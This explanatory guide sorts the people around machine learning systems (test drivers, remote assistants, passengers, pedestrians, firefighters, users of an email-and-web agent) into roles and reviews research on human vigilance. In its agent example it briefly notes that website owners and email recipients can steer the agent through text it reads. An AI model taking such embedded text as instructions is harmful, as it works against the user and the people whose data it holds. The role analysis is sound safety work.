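# Human roles around machine learning systems, from monitors to third parties, and how each changes risk

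## Basic terms for roles, risk and safeguards

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems help to drive cars, read medical scans, guide robots and carry out tasks on the internet. Some people watch the system, some answer its questions, some only use it, and some have nothing to do with it but can still be harmed by it. An argument that the system is safe usually relies on assumptions about what these people will notice and do, and it fails if those assumptions are false.

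A single robotaxi trip involves most of these people. The trip runs on city streets because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped its US freeway trips in November 2026 after a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

- While the company is still testing the car, a test driver sits behind the wheel. The safety of the trip assumes that this person watches the road the whole way and takes over in time, with no prompt. That makes the test driver a *monitor*.
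- Once the test driver is gone, a remote assistant somewhere else may answer when the software cannot resolve a situation. The assumption is that the car sends the question, and that the assistant grasps the scene well enough to settle it. A person who settles particular questions or outputs in this way is an *approver*.
- The passenger is an *end user*, of whom the trip assumes only ordinary conduct, such as keeping the doors shut.
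- The pedestrian at the crossing is a *third party*, who never agreed to any of this. The trip assumes that people on foot behave roughly as the designers expected.

A fifth role is the *supervisor*, who sets goals and limits for one or more systems and attends to each only at intervals.

Passengers should not be counted on for more. They sometimes have a problem to notice, such as a sudden stop, wrong turn or crash (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*), but they may be asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man going home from a party in Los Angeles who remembered soft music from the speakers and then firefighters opening the door.

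### Harm, risk and what remains

Safety engineers have a vocabulary for such assumptions, and *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study from the US National Academies, adapts it to systems that learn from data. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, whether or not they use the system, or damage to property or the environment. The committee deliberately covered only physical harm and left privacy, fairness and financial loss to others. This definition is too narrow for software agents, because an agent that exposes a stranger's medical records harms the stranger without physically injuring anyone.

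*Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The simplest version, which the National Academies use in their research agenda, multiplies the two. This puts rare, catastrophic harms such as reactor meltdowns on the same scale as frequent, moderate ones such as car crashes. But it also assigns equal risk to a hazard that kills one person every year and one that kills a hundred people once a century, even though a public that accepts the first may well refuse the second.

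*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk falls below that level. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to debate where to set it, because no formula determines it. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline passenger would now. The committee cites a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

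A *safeguard* is anything, human or technical, that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a test driver or a second sensor. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are taken into account. The committee doesn't define the phrase, but its place in the procedure is clear enough. Engineers identify each hazard, add safeguards, and then have to show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

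When the safeguard is a person, the number that matters most is the *catch rate*, the share of dangerous failures that the person notices and corrects in time. If dangerous failures occur with frequency *f* and average severity *s*, and the person catches a share *c* of them, then

residual risk = *f* × *s* × (1 − *c*),

provided that the failures the person misses are no worse than the ones they catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test car makes one dangerous error in 1,000 trips. A driver who catches 99 percent of these errors leaves one uncaught error in 100,000 trips. A driver who catches 90 percent leaves one in 10,000. The second driver still looks good by most standards, and the residual risk is ten times higher.

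People also add risk that the formula leaves out. The committee's examples are a passenger who blocks a sensor or hits a switch by accident, and a human controller who loses track of the situation and takes the wrong action.

### Why machine learning leaves work for people

The errors of a machine learning component are statistical because of how engineers train it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its errors on the training examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss would not guarantee zero errors on the images the model processes after deployment. Engineers can estimate how many errors to expect under given conditions, but they cannot list them all and fix each one.

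Errors are also spread unevenly across cases. Training rewards a low average error, so a model tends to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and rare cases are often the dangerous ones. The National Academies describe an image classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. They also describe a common problem in medicine, where an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital makes more errors after a hospital with a very different mix of patients adopts it.

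The system may also encounter things its training data never contained. City streets are what the committee calls an open world, in which new kinds of vehicles, obstacles and behaviour keep appearing. Ideally the system would recognise a novelty and slow down or ask for help. Novelty detectors exist, but they share a weakness with the models they monitor. A model learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones in a respect that never varied in the training data, the model represents it as something familiar, and the detector cannot flag it. The component that checks whether the car is still within the conditions its engineers planned for can fail in a similar way. Worse, engineers cannot test before deployment whether their data varied in all the respects that will matter.

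A car that misreads a strange object with high confidence won't request help from the remote assistant, so the assistant's skill makes no difference. Someone who is already watching might catch the error, but once the test driver leaves the car, nobody on board has that duty. Failures can also be less clear-cut than a single confident error. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber vehicle under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, the perception software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

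Learned components fall far short of the reliability that safety engineers normally demand. The best image classifier the National Academies cite, a model from 2019, reached 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. They compare this with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999 percent correct. The classifier's 3 percent error rate is 30 million times that limit.

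The comparison is rough. An ImageNet score measures errors per image, while safety standards typically count dangerous failures per hour of operation or per demand. A car sees the same pedestrian in many successive images, often with radar and lidar as well, and most misread images hurt nobody. The classifier is also old, but a newer one with 99.9 percent accuracy would still have an error rate a million times the target. The committee is therefore probably still right that better learning alone will not close the gap and that the rest of the system has to make up the difference.

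A person can supply only part of that difference. If the committee's numbers are right, a monitor who caught 99 percent of errors would reduce them by a factor of 100, but the required factor is 30 million. Other sensors, fault detection and cautious driving would have to provide most of the reduction. The experts still ask for human help. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University quoted in Lab Manager's coverage of the study, wants processes "both automated and human" to detect novelties and deal with them.

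### Four terms for the limits of attention

*Workload* is the demand a task makes on a person's attention and time. Too much delays responses, as when three cars send questions to one remote assistant at once, and too little lets attention drift. The National Academies cite studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks grew more complex and as one person had more robots to watch.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in how reliably people detect rare signals as they spend longer on watch. Psychologists measured it in laboratories long before anyone tested a driverless car. It is a problem for the test drivers of these cars, whose job is largely to wait for a rare signal.

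*Automation complacency* means checking a system less than its failure rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Checking a reliable system less often than an unreliable one can be sensible, so fewer checks alone don't show complacency.

*Automation bias* means following a system's advice instead of checking for oneself, including when the advice is wrong. While a complacent test driver fails to look at the road, a remote assistant with automation bias may look at the video and still accept the software's interpretation of it.

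### What a driving level does and does not settle

A level of automation describes what the machine does. A role describes what a person must do. It is tempting to read the second off the first, especially with road vehicles, where the usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). SAE International is an engineering standards body, and its scale has six levels. In shortened form:

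| Level | What the machine does | What the design expects of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Watches continually and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches continually and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | All driving, under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | All driving, under defined conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
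| 5 | All driving, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for human roles. In 2025 the National Academies cited Tesla's Autopilot as an example of Level 2 and a Mercedes system then available in California and Nevada as an example of Level 3. A robotaxi that carries passengers with no driver is Level 4.

The right-hand column lists the roles that the design expects the human user to play, whatever the person actually does. SAE International defines the levels partly by these expected roles. In the 2018 edition of the same document, for example, someone who falls asleep in the driver's seat with a Level 3 feature engaged remains the "fallback-ready user", the person who must respond to an alert. The level therefore stays the same even though the safeguard is gone.

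Manufacturers assign each feature a level based on what they intend the feature to do, and according to the 2018 edition, no complete set of tests could verify that assignment. A higher level does not mean a safer car, and SAE International states in the 2026 edition that the document is not a safety standard.

The level also doesn't show which people a particular trip needs. Under the 2018 edition, a feature designed for Level 4 stays Level 4 on a test vehicle, even though a test driver must watch it and intervene. The test driver's presence does change who is responsible for catching errors. In Streetsblog SF's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a "level two loophole" in which a company testing Level 3, 4 or 5 technology on public roads points to the human minding the vehicle,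 calls the whole system Level 2, and tries to escape regulators' oversight that way.

BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines *remote assistance* as information or advice that a remote operator gives to an automated vehicle, its occupants or other road users when some event calls for it. The operator does not drive. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, adds that the help is particularly useful in situations beyond the system's design capabilities, so the assistant tends to get the hard cases. A Level 4 car can receive such advice and remain Level 4, but the 2018 edition classifies it as Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to take over after a failure.

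So the same Level 4 car may have a monitor on board during testing, a remote approver once it is in service, and end users who have no duties in operating it. The owner of an ordinary Level 2 car has the monitor's job, often without training. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, calls this person a supervisor, as many authors do, and argues that Level 2 safety depends on whether the person can intervene effectively. He also warns that drivers who think the car is closer to Level 4 may not see why they have to keep paying attention.

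Koopman argues that the SAE levels describe the car from an engineer's point of view and include too little about the duties of the person inside. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), he proposes classifying vehicles by the user's responsibilities instead. This is one of several competing ways to classify the people around a system.

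## How to list the people around a system and assign each a role

One practical way to list the people around a system, before assigning them roles, is to follow a single use of it from preparation to clean-up. The list includes everyone who is inside the system, near it or connected to it, everyone who prepares or repairs it, everyone who turns up when it fails, and everyone whose data passes through it. For a robotaxi, this includes the technician who calibrated the sensors overnight and the firefighter who attends a crash. For a program that answers email, it includes everyone who has ever written to the inbox.

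Then ask the same questions about each person, for one task at a time:

- Must they notice trouble with no prompt? If that means watching continuously, they are a monitor, whatever their job title.
- Does the system ask for them, and does it wait for the answer? Anyone who settles its question is an approver.
- What can they change, and how fast? Power over goals and limits points to a supervisor. Someone who can change nothing in time is no safeguard against that failure.
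- Have they had training for this task?
- Do they know the system is there?
- Can they leave, or refuse to deal with it?

Anyone left without a duty is an end user if they use the system and a third party if they don't.

The distinction between monitor and approver matters most for safety. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman bases it on who has to notice the problem. A monitor has to notice it themselves, so they have to keep watching. An approver only has to be available and decide well, because the automation notices the problem and requests help. A monitor typically fails by missing something, and an approver by giving a wrong or late answer.

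Many safeguards that exist on paper are too slow in practice. Suppose a remote employee has a stop button, and video delay, recognition and reaction together take two seconds (an invented figure). A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time, before it starts to brake. The employee can stop a car that is heading for a closed road, but can't save a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. The list should record that limit next to the employee's role.

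Whether people know about a system and can leave it matters most for those without duties. A passenger knows that the car drives itself and can take a bus instead. A pedestrian may recognise the car but can't give up crossing streets, and a loan applicant may never learn that software produced a credit score. The less people know and the harder it is for them to leave, the less anyone making a safety argument can reasonably expect of them.

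Putting the questions to the people themselves is worthwhile because their answers may differ from the design documents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report a study by Shome and colleagues in which users of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. A designer may have listed those users as safeguards, but they could hardly fill that role without knowing they had it.

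### What the published schemes include

The oldest scheme still in wide use has ten levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 it acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

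The scale describes one operator and one machine. It leaves out passengers and passers-by, and whether the operator is awake, trained or busy with something else. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by splitting the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. For instance, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram automates much of the analysis, while a radiologist still decides on follow-up tests. This is an improvement because a system rarely has a single level of automation, but the scheme still leaves out the patient.

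Mobile robots made the people nearby harder to ignore. In 2003 Jean Scholtz, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguished five roles: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. The bystander shares a space with the robot but has no job involving it. Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, were developing a separate method for evaluating that role. This makes sense because tests on trained operators are a poor guide to how a stranger in a corridor will react.

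A later survey chapter, *Problem Domains in HRI* (human-robot interaction), adds an "information consumer", who uses what a robot reports without controlling it, and a "mentor", which is a robot that teaches or leads a person. The extended list therefore mixes human and machine roles, and anyone who borrows from it should check which is which. Neither version has a separate role for someone who only answers the robot's questions.

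That person is central to Koopman's scheme, which covers robots and vehicles and has six roles. Each can be on site or remote.

- An operator continuously controls at least one aspect of the machine, such as steering.
- A supervisor watches the automation and intervenes when needed.
- A decider answers specific requests, for example about the colour of a traffic light.
- A responder deals with incidents the automation can't handle.
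- A person on standby waits to take up one of the other roles.
- A maintainer charges, cleans, checks and repairs.

Koopman includes standby because staff who are waiting have to be alert enough to respond in time, and if they are not all qualified for every role, someone has to send each request to the right person. The scheme covers jobs very well but gives almost no roles to people who don't work with the system, such as passengers and pedestrians, who appear only as people to help or protect.

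*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for software agents by what the user does. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent does the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

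The scheme defines a user as whoever sends the agent its initial request, and that may be another AI agent. It therefore excludes everyone who made no request but is affected by the agent, such as the people whose messages it reads. It also allows the "approver" to be something other than a person.

The table matches these terms to the five roles. The fit is rough, especially for the levels, which describe divisions of labour more than people.

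| Scheme | Monitor | Supervisor | Approver | End user | Third party | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank; Parasuraman and colleagues | None | Levels 7 to 9, roughly | Level 5; level 6 if silence means consent | None | None | Levels 1 to 4 and 10 |
| Scholtz, with the survey's additions | None | Supervisor | None | Information consumer | Bystander | Operator, mechanic, peer, mentor |
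| Koopman | Supervisor | None | Decider | None | None | Operator, responder, standby, maintainer |
| Feng and colleagues | Observer with a duty to watch | Consultant | Approver | Observer with no such duty | None | Operator, collaborator |

The term "supervisor" needs particular care because sources use it in conflicting ways. Koopman's supervisor must watch continuously. In undersea robotics, supervisory control means nearly the opposite, because the machine runs by itself for short periods and the person intermittently takes control or reprograms it. Scholtz's supervisor likewise oversees a whole situation, possibly with several robots. If a company promises that "a supervisor is responsible for every vehicle", one reader will picture a person staring at a single video feed and another will picture a person with twenty vehicles on a screen, two arrangements with very different expected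 catch rates.

The term "operator" is less confusing. In most schemes it means someone who does the work directly, with or without the machine's help. Operators fall outside the five roles, which cover people around a machine that is doing the work itself, but a monitor who grabs the steering wheel becomes an operator at that moment.

### The trouble with "human in the loop"

Companies and regulators often skip these schemes and specify only that there will be a human in the loop. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace the phrase to military control engineering. The earliest published use they found is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers in that field treated the person aiming a weapon as a component to be replaced where possible, and thought the system worked best when the person's task was no more complex than a simple amplifier's. Anderson and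 Fort count ten meanings since then, including a simulation with live participants, a person who trains an algorithm, and any human involvement at all. The phrase now often refers to human control over a system. In 2019, for example, a European Union expert group used it for the ability to intervene in every decision a system makes.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the term "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test. A person is *in* the loop if the system can't produce an effective output without them, and *on* the loop if it produces outputs by default but the person can stop or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

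Levels 5 and 6 are only one step apart on the ten-level scale, but the test shows that they give the person different roles. At level 5 the system needs the person's approval to act, so the person is a gate, and if they have fallen asleep the action never happens. At level 6 the system acts unless the person objects in time, so the person is a switch, and the action happens on schedule even if they are asleep. A gate isn't always safer, since a car that waits for an answer in a live traffic lane creates its own hazard, but anyone making a safety argument has to state which of the two roles it relies on.

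A gate also does little to ensure good judgement. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is still in the loop by this definition, but Baum and Laux say that this alone does not count as oversight. A well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes a more mathematical approach. It uses the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute in principle. An oracle machine is an ordinary computing process, *T*, that can pause, send a query *w* to an outside source, and receive the answer *f*(*w*) without computing it. Here the outside source is the human. A query is *real* if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The human may also answer any query with an emergency stop, which ends the process with no output and doesn't count towards making a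 query real.

This gives three arrangements, each of which corresponds to a known kind of mathematical object:

- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can halt the machine, but if they let it run, its output depends only on its input. The machine computes a total function, one that has a definite value for every input whoever is watching.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. This is a many-one reduction.
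- In *involved interaction* there is more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, and the machine continues to compute between them. This is a Turing reduction.

For example, a car's route planner could present one route to accept or reject, list several to choose from, or go back and forth with the driver about destinations, timing and stops. Some of these designs can be mathematically equivalent, since twenty fixed yes-or-no questions have the same effect as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. As Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, this equivalence holds only for an idealised human. A real driver can answer twenty questions but can't read a list of a million routes.

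The formalism is useful for detecting questions whose answers can't change the outcome. A person who is asked only such questions is at most an emergency brake, however often the system consults them. That role can still be vital, since "trivial" here describes only the computation. But the formalism leaves out too much to be used for assigning roles. The oracle replies instantly, so reaction time isn't represented. Chiodo and colleagues also write that "computationally, it makes no difference what precipitated the human input", though they add that it does matter for safety. I think it matters a great deal, because an approver responds when the system asks, while a monitor has to notice when to step in.

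### Cases that don't fit neatly

One person often has two roles, so the sorting questions apply to one task at a time. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is an approver for lane changes. The driver has no role during emergency braking, but a driver who can adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand sets a limit on it, as a supervisor does. A driver who must also watch the road is a monitor too, and every lane-change question interrupts that task.

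Baum and Laux also worry that people who are part of a process lose the distance they need to judge it. They suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing the system to show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The review seems more dependable because it still works if the driver ignores the display, but it comes too late to help on that trip.

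Roles can also change within seconds. A remote assistant who has just identified a traffic light may next get a request that amounts to "what do I do now?" By Koopman's definition, the assistant is then a responder, with an open-ended problem and no proposed answer to check. The assistant has the same desk and screen but may not have been trained for this task. For every such change, the list should record what triggers it, how much time the person has, and what they know when it starts. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, according to Chiodo and colleagues, the system first warned the test driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a human reaction takes. Nobody could have gone from monitor to operator in that time, so the driver had to notice the danger before the warning.

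Maintainers do most of their safety work before anything goes wrong. A technician who miscalibrates a sensor can cause a failure weeks later, when questions about intervention don't apply. It is simplest to list maintainers separately, as Koopman does, and ask instead which faults they must find and how anyone would know if they missed one. Some of their work still fits the five roles. For example, a remote technician who decides whether a car can continue after it reports a minor malfunction mid-trip is an approver.

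Emergency responders are harder to classify because they are professionals with power over the scene, who may close the road, force a door or pull someone out. But a firefighter doesn't work for the robotaxi company, didn't choose to deal with its car, and can't leave. That makes the firefighter a third party, even if the company's crash plan depends on the fire service. A company that wants to count on firefighters has to give them what it gives its own staff, including instructions and a number to call. It also has to consider the danger to them. Koopman points out that damaged sensors may make a crashed vehicle's behaviour harder to control, and that finding out whether someone is trapped underneath may require reviewing the events before the crash.

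The list should also include people whom a model scores but who never see it. A loan applicant, for example, is a third party to the model because the bank uses it and the applicant only deals with the bank. Applicants can't notice an error in a score they never see, and they can leave only by giving up the loan. The bank employee who makes the final decision looks like a safeguard. But in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues read the case as one in which an endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring, because a human came last in the process but the score had in effect settled the matter. An employee who nearly always follows the score should therefore be listed as an approver with a low catch rate.

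### A robotaxi service, person by person

The answers below are for a hypothetical but typical driverless passenger service. Staff know about the system and can quit, so the column on knowledge and exit matters only for the last three rows.

| Person | Must notice unprompted? | Does the car ask? | What they can change, and how fast | Training | Knows of it? Can leave? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
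| Fleet manager | No | No | Service area and operating limits; minutes to days | Yes | Yes; yes | Supervisor |
| Remote assistant | No | Yes | The answer to one question; seconds | Yes | Yes; yes | Approver |
| Remote incident responder | No | Yes, or someone calls | The plan for a stuck or crashed car; minutes | Yes | Yes; yes | Approver with no proposed answer |
| Roadside crew | No | No, a dispatcher does | Can drive or tow the car; after travelling there | Yes | Yes; yes | Operator once at the controls |
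| Depot technician | Yes, during inspections | Sometimes, through warnings | Whether the car goes out; hours | Yes | Yes; yes | Maintainer |
| Passenger | No | Perhaps to shut a door | Can ask the car to pull over | No | Yes; by not riding | End user |
| Pedestrian | No | No | Can make the car brake by stepping out | No | Often; no | Third party |
| Firefighter | No | No | Can block the car or the road; after arriving | Varies | On arrival; no | Third party |

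Only the technician has to notice problems unprompted, and only while the car is parked. Nobody monitors the car on the road, so when it makes a confident error and never requests help, no human catches the error, however many assistants the company hires. To catch such errors, the company would need what Koopman calls remote supervision, in which someone continuously watches each car and has controls that act quickly enough.

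The roles also depend on one another. Suppose the car stops for something in its lane and asks the remote assistant whether it can safely drive over the object. The assistant, acting as an approver, wrongly says yes, and the object jams under the car. An incident responder then has to work out what happened, a member of a roadside crew drives the car away as its operator, and a technician at the depot looks for damage. Each of them relies on what the previous person recorded. According to Koopman, assistants' mistakes have triggered incidents on the road, although the industry maintains that assistants have no responsibility for safety. Assistants therefore belong on the list twice, as a safeguard and as a source of risk.

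Koopman also mentions gig workers who close doors that passengers have left open. Such a worker has a task but no wider duty, and may have no training, so the service should rely on them only to close the door.

### A software agent with access to email and the web

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference and reply to everyone who has written about it. The agent can read and send email, browse the web and make bookings. The developer has set it to ask before paying for anything, but not before sending email.

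| Person | Must notice unprompted? | Does the agent ask? | What they can change, and how fast | Training | Knows of it? Can leave? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | No | Before payments | The goal at any time; payments beforehand; sent email never | Little | Yes; yes | Supervisor, approver for payments, end user |
| IT administrator | No | No | Which accounts and sites the agent can reach; hours | Yes | Yes; yes | Supervisor |
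| Security analyst | Yes, in periodic log reviews | No | Can cut off access; after the fact | Yes | Yes; yes | Supervisor |
| Person who receives an email | No | Perhaps, in the message | Can influence the agent by replying | No | Perhaps not; not easily | Third party |
| Person mentioned in old messages | No | No | Nothing | No | No; no | Third party |
| Website owner | No | No | Can block the agent, or influence it through the page's text | No | Perhaps; partly | Third party |

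The security analyst has to notice trouble without being prompted, but is not a monitor because they review the logs weekly rather than watching continuously. Any leak they find in the logs has already happened, so the review can prevent only later leaks.

In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, this is roughly a level 4 agent and its user is an approver. That role is correct for payments but misleading for email, because nobody approves the messages. The agent could attach the wrong file and send a colleague's medical details to a hotel without anyone checking first, and the scheme has no role for that colleague.

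Changing a single setting changes the manager's role. If the agent has to ask before it sends a message, the manager becomes an approver for email as well. If the developer instead adds a 30-second window in which the manager can cancel a message, the manager is a switch, and catches errors only while watching the screen. The model and its tools are the same in all three versions, which supports Feng and colleagues' main argument that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

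They also propose measuring autonomy by running the agent on test tasks and increasing the user's involvement until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish the job. Preventing it from harming a colleague could take a quite different number of people, since an agent can book the trip perfectly and still leak the file.

Suppose the agent hands the hotel booking to a second agent. By Feng and colleagues' definition, the first agent is the second one's user. If the second agent asks for approval, the request may go to software, and the record will then show an approval that no person gave. Whoever makes the list should trace every approval to a named person and leave the cell empty where there isn't one.

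## Monitors who must notice failures without being told

A monitor has to notice a failure without being prompted, whereas an approver can do other work until a question arrives. The test driver of a robotaxi may watch ordinary traffic all week before the car does something wrong for two seconds, with no warning on the dashboard.

To catch the failure, the driver has to notice it, understand it, act while there is still time, and do the right thing. If N, U, T and R stand for success at these steps, then

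catch rate = P(N) × P(U | N) × P(T | N, U) × P(R | N, U, T),

where the vertical bar means "given". P(U | N), for example, is the probability that the driver understands the failure, given that they have noticed it. Someone who manages each step 95 percent of the time catches only 81 percent of failures (0.95⁴). To catch 99 percent, they would have to manage each step about 99.75 percent of the time.

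Each probability in the formula has to come from cases that got through the earlier steps, though the steps don't have to be independent. Multiplying a detection rate from one experiment by a braking rate from another can give a badly wrong result, because the steps share the same limited time. A driver who notices late has less time to think and brake, so the later probabilities drop too. The catch rate also can't exceed the probability of the weakest step, so if a monitor notices only half of all failures, better brakes can't raise the catch rate above 50 percent.

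The right action depends on the controls a monitor has. Koopman includes remote monitors whose only control may be a big red button that shuts the system down. Such a monitor can only stop the car, even if it is on a railway crossing.

Drivers can look straight at a hazard without understanding that they need to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to an object in its path, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one of the drivers (28 percent) hit the object with their eyes on it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

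### What happens to attention on a long watch

Research on how well monitors notice failures began with a military problem. In the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to do well, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

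Mackworth's clock test (1948) was a simple version of the monitor's job. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes how participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps for two hours and responded whenever it made a double step. The National Academies' review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, it started within the first few minutes.

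This curve describes groups. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals rarely follow it closely, so a company can't infer from it that a particular test driver will stay attentive for the first 15 minutes.

A 10 percent decline is manageable in many jobs. The greater worry for a monitor of a good machine learning system is that signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six discs and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Such rows made up between 2 and 36 percent of the total. When they were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the same problem in a task resembling baggage screening. Observers missed 7 percent of targets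 when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Dangerous failures of a mature driving system are far rarer than the targets in either experiment.

People on watch detect fewer signals when they have to inspect more harmless events per minute, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A sudden change in pace can make detection worse. In a 1975 experiment that the National Academies chapter describes, participants who moved from a slow stream of events to a fast one did considerably worse than those who had the fast stream throughout. A test driver who leaves an empty road for a busy junction may face a similar problem.

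Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, doubts that the laboratory decline tells us much about real work. He argues that experimenters produce it by imposing a pointless vigil on people who didn't choose it. One study supports his position, finding that mammogram readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline over time. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving have consistently found drivers getting worse at detecting critical events, and that similar declines occur in surveillance and military monitoring. A test driver's job is probably closer to those tasks than to mammography, because a mammogram stays still until the reader has decided.

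### Too little to do, or too little attention left

Psychologists have argued for decades about why people monitoring for signals report fewer of them over time. A person may become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower *sensitivity*), want more evidence before responding (a stricter *criterion*), or stop looking for a while (a *lapse*).

Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions about the first two possibilities, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the disagreement since then in *The vigilance decrement*. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a drop in sensitivity in the large majority of 138 experimental conditions. But critics later noticed a flaw in the way many experiments measure sensitivity. When people almost never give false alarms, a stricter criterion can reduce only their correct detections, and the standard calculation then shows a loss of sensitivity that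 may not exist.

The critics tested this by asking people to pick out names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Responses to these lures and the real targets showed that people's criterion for responding became stricter over time, but their sensitivity did not decline. More recently, researchers reanalyzed a large dataset that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity and found lapses instead. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss sensitivity losses altogether, and they doubt that any single explanation will cover every task.

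Researchers also disagree about why monitoring performance declines. According to the *depletion* account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. Performance tends to decline more steeply when signals are harder to tell apart, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. People also find monitoring taxing. In one study, reported fatigue more than doubled over a 40-minute vigil, and other experiments found raised stress hormones.

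The *underload* account says that the task is so dull that people's minds wander. People report more off-task thoughts as a session continues, and in some experiments they do better when the task is more engaging or comes with a second one. Researchers who try to reconcile the two accounts often propose that people perform best at a moderate level of demand. In one experiment, performance declined under low and high demand but not in between, though this result doesn't always replicate. Another theory is that people have as much attention as before but gradually lose control over where it goes, which would explain how someone can be tired of watching the road and still have plenty of attention for a phone.

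If lapses in attention came only from underload, a bored test driver should have more to do, but more work would be harmful if they came only from depletion. The evidence is mixed, so the safest approach is to make any extra activity part of the watching, such as calling out hazards aloud, because an unrelated task competes with watching.

### Reliable automation gets fewer checks

Experiments on complacency show the effects of that competition. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the first experiment.

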